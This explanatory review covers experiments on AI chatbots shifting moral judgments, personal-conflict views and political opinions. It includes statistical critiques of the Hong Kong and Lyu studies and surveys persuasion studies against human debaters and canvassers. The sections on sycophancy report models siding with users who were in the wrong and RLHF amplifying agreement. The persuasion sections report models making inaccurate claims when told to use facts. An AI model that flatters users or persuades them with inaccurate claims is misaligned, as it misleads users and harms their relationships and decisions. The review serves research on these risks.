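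Random assignment shows that the chatbot raised *D*, by 0.63 units compared with the control group. An indirect effect of −0.52 then implies that people who scored one unit higher on *D* rated abortion rights about 0.8 points lower, but this is only a correlation between people. Kunnari and colleagues note that people with high *D* scores tended to be more religious in Conway and Gawronski's original research. Religious people are also more likely to oppose abortion, which could produce the correlation even if raising someone's *D* score doesn't change their opinion of abortion.

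It is also odd that a higher *D* went with opposition to policies as different as mandatory vaccination and the death penalty, since people who oppose one often don't oppose the other. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a preference for inaction, saying that people who worry about doing wrong would rather keep existing policies than take responsibility for new ones. A simpler possibility is that some participants were more likely than others to say no, both to harmful acts in the dilemmas and to policies. Asking whether to keep an existing policy would help separate these explanations, because people who prefer inaction should say yes.

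Lyu and colleagues warn that developers who give an AI fixed moral principles to make it safe may end up spreading those principles among its users, an effect they call covert "moral engineering". The shifts in people's judgments on the dilemmas support this concern for people who discuss a series of moral problems with an AI that always argues from the same principle. The policy results are much weaker evidence that such an AI would also change people's politics.

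### A chatbot that argues against people's first answers

The Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues used everyday offences, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, instead of life-and-death dilemmas. The chatbot, which ran on ByteDance's Doubao model, discussed four scenarios with each participant, spending five minutes on each. It had hidden instructions to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach". For the other four scenarios, participants rated the offence but talked to a second chatbot about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

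If a participant's first rating of an offence was above 5 on the nine-point scale, the chatbot argued for leniency. If the rating was below 5, it argued for a stricter view, and if the rating was exactly 5, it argued for a randomly chosen side. Of the 53 participants, 47 returned after about two weeks to rate the scenarios again. The table shows the average ratings for participants with complete data. Only 26 people had complete data for the stricter arguments, because many had rated none of the four offences below 5.

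| Chatbot's arguments | People | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| For leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None (neutral chat) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

When the results for leniency and strictness were combined, the chatbot had a small effect on how much punishment people wanted right after the conversation (p = 0.026), but no significant effect two weeks later (p = 0.62). Arguments for leniency did not significantly change punishment ratings. Ratings were significantly higher after arguments for a stricter view, but only at the follow-up, which is strange for a persuasive effect. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only how immoral the acts were.

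They also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because participants rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since a person can notice that a chatbot is pushing a view and still like it, and the ratings did not measure whether participants had noticed.

The abstract says that the shifts grew stronger over the two weeks, with Cohen's d rising from between 0.74 and 1.58 to between 1.04 and 2.07. The d values for the overall index, which combines both directions, are far smaller, at 0.18 and 0.41. But most of these numbers seem to be mislabelled. Arguments for a stricter view raised ratings by 1.25 points on average, with a reported d of 1.58 and a p-value of 0.001. If the d were really 1.58, the p-value would be far lower. The p-value fits if 1.58 is instead the standard deviation of participants' changes, the number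 by which the average change should have been divided. Recalculating from the reported averages and test results gives different effects:

| Measure | Reported d, right after | Recalculated | Reported d, two weeks later | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter view | 1.58 | 0.79 | 2.27 | 0.65 |
| Leniency (same 26 people) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| Overall index | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

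(The paper's text gives 2.27, while its abstract gives 2.07.) Teng and colleagues report a d above 0.8 for the half-point drop among all 47 people, but the same calculation gives about 0.6. The immediate effects are still moderate to fairly large, but the recalculated values became smaller over the two weeks. The average shifts grew slightly in scale points, by amounts that could easily be due to chance. The reported d values rose because people's changes became more varied.

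### Regression to the mean

A more serious problem with the two-week result is regression to the mean. When people give an unusually high or low answer, their next answer tends to be closer to the average, because the first was partly a matter of chance. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* introduces the idea with an example from Francis Galton, who described it over a century ago after finding that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves.

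If everyone's settled rating of an offence is 5, but on any given day they are equally likely to answer 3, 5 or 7, then those who first answer 7 and those who first answer 3 will both average 5 the next time. A chatbot that argues for leniency with the first group and strictness with the second will appear to have moved both by two points, even if it had no effect.

Teng and colleagues' chatbot always argued in the direction that regression to the mean would have moved the ratings anyway. The stable average in the neutral chats does little to rule out regression, because it combines high and low first ratings. If the high ones fell and the low ones rose, the average would hardly change.

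Having the same people take part in both conditions usually helps because regression to the mean should then affect both about equally, as *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* notes for medical trials. In the Hong Kong experiment, however, the overall index scored the two conditions differently. After a persuasive conversation, a fall from a high rating and a rise from a low one both counted as success. After a neutral chat, rises counted as positive and falls as negative, so they cancelled out. Regression could therefore raise the index for the persuasive chatbot without raising it for the control.

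The likely size of the problem can be estimated roughly. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, the correlation between ratings a week apart was 0.66. With a correlation of *r*, the expected movement is:

expected movement towards the average = (1 − r) × distance from the average

First ratings in Hong Kong averaged about 6.1. If they were as unstable as those in the other study, regression to the mean alone would lower the high ratings by about 0.5 points and raise the low ones by about 1.0 over the two weeks. The actual shifts were about 0.7 and 1.5. This estimate is crude, since people may have steadier opinions about rude husbands and unfair managers than about sacrificing strangers, but regression could account for a large part of the lasting shift.

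Teng and colleagues reply that their supplementary analyses rule this out. They split the control ratings by whether they began above or below 5, and compared each group with the persuaded ratings that began on the same side. Right after the conversations, the persuaded ratings had moved but the control ratings had not. This is a fair comparison and good evidence of an immediate effect, although the result for leniency was only just significant (p = 0.045).

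Teng and colleagues' analysis of the follow-up is less convincing. Between the second and third ratings, control ratings that had begun above 5 fell significantly, while the persuaded ratings, which had already fallen, stayed about the same. The researchers interpret this stability as lasting persuasion. But the control ratings could also have been falling later to a similar level, which both sets would have reached whether or not the chatbot had argued for leniency. The researchers do not report a comparison of the first and last ratings in both sets, which would help to settle the question. When first ratings were low, the change between the second and third ratings did not differ significantly between the persuaded and control scenarios.

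*The need to control for regression to the mean* describes two social psychology studies whose effects were no longer statistically significant after such a correction. The researchers had removed extreme first ratings so that the conditions started out alike. Removing data also makes real effects harder to detect, especially in an experiment with only 47 people.

Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than ordinary social influence, because earlier research found that people stop conforming to others' opinions within about three days. Even if the two-week shift is real, the comparison is uneven, because a five-minute discussion gives people reasons they can remember later, which they don't get from just learning what others think.

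The persuasive chatbot might also have moved ratings towards the middle by making people think about the offence from several sides. The control chats about cats and dogs can't rule this out. Choosing the direction of the arguments at random, whatever the participant's first rating, would deal with both this problem and regression. Lyu and colleagues did this by randomly assigning people to a deontological or a utilitarian chatbot. Regression would have affected both groups about equally, so it can't explain the gap that remained after two weeks. Their experiment is therefore the stronger evidence that a moral shift can last that long, at least when people return to the same dilemmas.

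## Advice that takes the user's side in personal conflicts

The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment argued against people's first answers, but an AI asked about a quarrel with a friend is more likely to agree with the user. AI models tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user regardless of the merits. A user who is already fairly sure of being right may therefore become more certain after asking.

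Persuasion experiments test whether people move towards a side the researchers chose, whereas a sycophantic AI takes the side of whoever is using it. If two flatmates each complain to it about the same argument over the washing-up, it may support both, as the trained model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* often did. The flatmates then move further apart while their average opinion stays the same. This can happen even if the developer only wanted a pleasant assistant and the flatmates only wanted advice.

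### How often models endorse what users do

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues posted an earlier version under the same title in October 2025. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, date from 2025 or earlier.

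The researchers used three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher. The second contained 2,000 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?" in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

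According to the abstract, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it would be a difference in percentage points. Only the first of the three uses a human rate that could have come out differently. The human rate for the forum posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues picked posts that the forum had condemned, and the article gives no human rate for the harmful statements. For the first and third sets, they also left out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which made up more than two-thirds of a typical model's replies. They found the same pattern when they counted these replies in other ways, but much of the time the models answered the question without passing judgment.

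### Approval compared with disapproval

Three experiments tested how such endorsement affects people. In the first two, participants read one of four conflicts from the forum and imagined themselves as the author. Forum users had judged each author wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done, and wrote a message to the other person. They then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the conflict by apologising, making things better or changing their own behaviour. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows how the ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, of people who got approval differed from those of people who got disapproval.

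| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The 10% fall in the live chat is about half a point, or a twelfth of the scale's range. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does and have already thought them over. In their messages to the other person, 75% of the people who got disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got approval.

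The tone of the reply did not significantly change either rating. Neither did the label, although participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Krügel and colleagues found much the same with the footbridge dilemma. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, told some people that their chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust in the chatbot but had no detectable effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the conflict.

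People also preferred the AI that approved of them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted it 6% to 9% more. In both the live chat and the first experiment, they said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral AI for comparison. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed the comparison AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The fall in willingness to repair is therefore a gap between people whose AI approved and people whose AI condemned them, and some of it may come from condemnation making people more willing to apologise. The researchers left out a neutral AI because people often took neutral replies as approval. That is a fair reason, but the experiments can't show how much approval alone does.

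A later experiment with 1,099 people did use a neutral AI for comparison. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that after one conversation about a conflict, people with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than people with a neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, so this doesn't contradict Cheng's results, but it suggests that agreement has a smaller effect when the comparison AI is neutral rather than critical.

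### Agreement compared with no advice

A user's alternative to asking an AI is often to decide without one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared the two with about 1,500 US adults and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest a sum of money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once, talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

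The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. If people took this at face value, those leaning towards a high answer should have gone higher and those leaning towards a low answer lower. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the change in the gap between the two groups:

change in gap = (effect on those leaning high) − (effect on those leaning low)

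The ordinary chatbot lowered choices by 0.113 SD among people who leaned high and raised them by 0.103 SD among people who leaned low. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank by 0.216 SD, about a fifth of its size without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would grow.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of considerations supported the user, and the gap was about the same as with no chat. Extra agreement therefore pushes people towards their first leaning, as Cheng's experiments imply, but the chatbot offset this by also giving them facts and counterarguments they had missed. People may also discount some of the flattery. Those who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than those who used it less.

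This reassuring result probably does not extend to quarrels. The chatbot in the experiment received a description of the whole problem and could fill in what the user had overlooked, but in a quarrel it has only one party's account, and the missing facts are mostly known to the other person. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view. The most informative test would compare getting an ordinary chatbot's advice about a real quarrel with getting no advice, and neither team did this.

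### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

Agreement may also change whom people want to ask next time. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three versions ran on GPT-4o, which tends to validate people by default, so the researchers added a step that removed affirming language from the neutral version's replies.

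Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. They still favoured friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale when their AI was sycophantic than when it was neutral (d = 0.19). This small effect appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The result compares groups and doesn't show change within each group, because the question at the start asked about AI chatbots in general.

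Feeling understood seems to be a large part of the reason. In a mediation analysis, it accounted for 59% of the effect, while perceived helpfulness accounted for 48% and better mood for 34%. The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Becoming more certain of one's own views did not explain the effect. The analysis relies partly on correlations, as do Lyu and colleagues' policy results, so people who simply liked their AI may have reported both that it understood them and that they would ask it again. Still, feeling understood was the only reaction to the conversations that grew over the three weeks, and it grew faster with the sycophantic AI, even though the AI kept no memory between conversations.

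A single conversation with a sycophantic AI can change what users expect from people close to them. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had talked with a sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

By the end of the three weeks, people with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with others. The researchers had planned this comparison only as exploratory. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice differed between the groups. Both groups felt equally understood by other people and were equally humble about their own opinions, and they did not differ significantly in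 how they rated themselves against others.

The group without an AI answered only the first and last surveys, so the weekly ratings can't show whether talking to any AI draws people away from human advisers. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found hints that it might. Its 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, and nobody had told the chatbot to take their side. People who used an ordinary chatbot, or one that remembered earlier sessions, became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had a profile of them from a survey showed no such drop for friends and experts. This study had no group without an AI, so the drop could have come from answering the same questions twice.

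### Do people follow the advice?

Willingness to apologise is only an intention. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, followed people for longer to see whether they act on a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

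By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. The chatbot gave suggestions in both kinds of conversation, so the 16-point difference measures how much more readily people followed advice on personal problems, but not how many would have done the same thing without a chatbot. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

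People reported their own behavior, so some may have claimed to follow advice because that seemed the right answer, and others may have counted things they already planned to do. But people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which is hard to explain if the chatbot only approved existing plans. The trial did not deliberately vary how sycophantic the chatbot was. Overall sycophancy in the conversations had no clear relation to whether people followed the advice, although flattery did in a later exploratory analysis.

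The advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, and at the follow-up the groups did not differ. People who followed the advice reported greater gains than those who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may both take advice and feel better for other reasons. One conversation is also a weak treatment for a troubled career or marriage, so the trial provides little evidence about regular use. It does show that people may act on an AI's advice without being any better off.

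### From ratings to more agreement

Sycophancy could reinforce itself. If users rate agreeable answers highly and developers train models to earn high ratings, later models will agree with users more. Researchers have tested parts of this loop separately.

The evidence that people prefer agreement is fairly good. Besides the higher ratings in Cheng's experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. But the preference seems to have a limit, because Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated their extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results are compatible if people like about as much agreement as current chatbots give, and dislike both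 condemnation and fawning.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied how such preferences enter training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common method of training an AI on ratings predicted by a program called a reward model. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they had several public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions.

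A simplified case of their analysis shows what training does with such a difference. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users in a share *p* of its replies, and agreeing replies score higher than corrections by an amount *g*. If *b* is how strongly training favours high scores, then:

new share = p × e^(b × g) / (p × e^(b × g) + 1 − p)

With *p* = 30%, *g* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the share rises to 41%. Doubling *b* raises it to 54%. If corrections score higher, *g* is negative and the same training makes the model agree less. If a model never agrees with mistakes, training has no such tendency to amplify.

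Shapira and colleagues checked this prediction by having a model write several replies to each question and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies increased agreement where the reward model favoured it and reduced agreement elsewhere. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its predecessor. All the questions were trivia or similar questions with correct answers. Reward models might favour agreement more often in a quarrel, where no fact contradicts the user, but the experiment did not test that.

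According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite reports attributing such a shift toward flattery to training that gave too much weight to users' short-term preferences.

None of these studies tested the whole feedback loop. They do not show that people who have spent months with an agreeable AI rate agreement even more highly, or that such ratings made the next model worse. Cheng's participants said they would use the AI again, but the study did not track whether they did.

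Newer models do not seem to be more sycophantic than older ones, although they should be if the loop were running unchecked. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and other leading models of September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The average imbalance has not changed significantly since 2024, so by this measure developers have not reduced the problem either.

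Conlon and Schwardmann's test used only each model's first reply, and the decisions were mostly about money and games. A model could stop excusing bad behaviour and still score the same. An Anthropic study of personal guidance, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that sycophancy is most common in relationship advice. Cheng's rates for personal conflicts come from older models, and the test can't establish whether newer models handle those conflicts better.

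## Political conversations in which the AI sets out to persuade

In experiments on political persuasion, the AI openly argues for a position the researchers chose, whatever the user thinks, whereas an AI that agrees with its users pushes different people in different directions. The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. From December 2024 to May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 AI models about political statements from a list of 707.

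Participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o raised agreement by 6.1 points on a 0–100 scale, and a conversation with GPT-4o raised it by 2.9 points more than the message did. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found that neither interactive conversations nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message, but a smaller study can easily miss a difference of three points.

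### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg's team varied the size of the model, its later training, its instructions and the information it had about the user. The table shows how much each change added to the AI's effect, in points on the agreement scale.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
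| Choosing each reply with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The reward model resembled those used in RLHF, except that it predicted changes in attitude instead of users' approval. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

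Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that near-future gains in persuasiveness will probably come more from later training and instructions than from larger models. That conclusion depends on how much larger the models become. The models they tested differed in computing power by a factor of more than 10,000. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, size would account for over 6 points between the smallest and the largest. The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is only indirect evidence about training, because OpenAI has not published the size of either.

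Personalisation had little effect, even with models trained on participants' age, politics and reasons for their views. People seem to differ less in which arguments persuade them than those who fear targeted propaganda assume.

### More claims, lower accuracy

Each AI received one of eight sets of instructions. The basic instructions were only to be as persuasive as possible, while others were to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or emphasise facts and evidence. The factual instructions worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic ones. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instructions, as did deep canvassing, a doorstep campaigning technique that relies on listening and sharing experiences.

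The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions in the study.

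These are correlations, because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. An AI that makes more claims may also write longer replies and seem more expert.

The changes that made an AI more persuasive often made it less accurate. Another AI, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the instructions called for facts. Combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at first. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

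False claims do not seem to be more persuasive than true ones. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. An AI that runs out of strong facts may fill its replies with weaker claims. In one test, telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was unlikely to detect a difference in persuasion. The study as a whole provides better evidence, because false claims did not predict additional persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

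### Elections and advertisements

Voters may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about rail policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether an AI can change such views. They ran experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and another on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Each participant exchanged three to five rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one side. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to the publisher's news service, Nature Asia.

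In all three countries, the conversations moved voters towards the candidate they liked less. In the US, AIs that backed Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's supporters towards him, and AIs that backed Harris moved Trump's supporters towards her. Arguments based on facts and policies persuaded people more than discussion of the candidates' characters. AIs that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to be truthful. The models may have learned fewer accurate arguments for those candidates, or the fact-checking may have been stricter on claims supporting them.

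Lin and colleagues report larger effects than earlier experiments had found for political advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that this compares different people in different settings. In August 2025, as part of an experiment with 12,988 people, they had some participants watch a 30-to-60-second video by a human advocate and others talk with an AI. Both argued that immigrants living in the US illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Compared with a control group, the video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the AI by 20.3.

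For a second issue, the minimum wage, the video failed to load, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect from an earlier experiment. The estimate was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the AI. The earlier experiment used an older Claude model and found no significant difference between the AI and human advocates.

A typical conversation contained about 600 words from the AI, far more than a short video can hold. The comparison therefore shows the effects of one conversation and one advertisement, but not which would win more votes for the same effort or money. Campaigns can show an advertisement to people who are waiting for something else, but they would have to get those people to agree to chat with an AI about tuition fees.

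### Which models persuade most

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues retested Grok 4 alongside three newer models on the same two issues, with 6,157 participants. Each AI argued against the participant's initial view. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the factual instructions from the *Science* study. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of people who took the AI's side.

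| Model | Both instructions | Plain | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude is generally the most persuasive model and Grok the least. That difference is fairly well supported. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, Claude's effect was 16.7 points and Grok's 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4. Claude's lead over GPT-5 is much less certain, and GPT-5 with plain instructions did as well as Claude at its best. Someone who wanted to persuade voters would give a model the instructions that work best for it, so averaging over both sets of instructions does not give the most useful ranking.

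Giving GPT-5 the factual instructions nearly halved its effect, which conflicts with the *Science* study. To find out why, Chen and colleagues had another AI rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Use of named sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their minds. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, was the strategy most strongly associated with larger changes, and rebutting the participant was the one most strongly associated with smaller changes.

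These relations may partly reflect how the AI responds to the user. An AI is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the user has started to agree, and to keep rebutting a user who hasn't. The ratings also measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the AI made. The drop for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in August. Telling an AI to use facts therefore does not reliably make it more persuasive, even if making many claims usually helps.

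### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

A skilled person in the same chat window is a harder test for an AI than an advertisement, because a person can answer questions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AIs with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The researchers did not tell these people whether their partner was a human or an AI. The conversations in the first three experiments were about ten UK policy proposals. The researchers instructed the AIs, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to use facts.

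| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies that everyone would argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

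None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments clearly did better than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on which group the human persuader belonged to. Conversations in which the human relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening were no more persuasive than conversations based mainly on facts.

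Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

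### Slowing the AI down

The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers tested whether these differences explained the AI's lead by adding a version that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote messages as short as the debaters'.

The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers set a new target each day to correct for earlier errors:

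new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned data already collected. If *E* were 50 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data, the new target would be (50 − 24) / 0.6, or about 43 words.

With these limits, the AI and the coached debaters tied, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants rated the limited AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on enjoyment and feeling understood.

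The AI's advantage over experts therefore seems to come from how much it can write rather than from better arguments at the same length. The debaters may even have been more persuasive per word. Their conversations averaged 4.7 exchanges, compared with 6.4 for the limited AI, so they matched its effect with roughly 280 words instead of 350.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain the results either. It accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, but the coached debaters were about as persuasive as an AI that made 12 claims per conversation. Judging from how much coaching increased the number of claims, the debaters seem to have made only four or five.

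The chat platform hindered the humans by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing before the other person had replied. The researchers had good reason for these rules, which kept AI-written text out of the human messages, but a campaigner with prepared answers might close some of the gap with the AI. The experiments also provide little evidence about conversations in person, or between people who already know and trust each other.

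### Donations

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI's advantage extends to giving money. The petition study had found that an AI that changes attitudes may not change actions to the same degree. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

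Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was about three times as large. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7 pence difference is well established. Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from larger gifts, because it raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did.

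The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in earlier research. The canvassers had more experience of the cause but were working by text. The money was also a small windfall, and people may be harder to persuade when they have to commit their own money every month.

### How much remains

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. From the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated the proposals again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When people from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

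Earlier studies had shorter follow-ups. In the *Science* study, a little over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect in their study remained after more than a month. The three studies involved different people and questions, but together they suggest that most of the shift disappears within weeks and much of the rest within a year.

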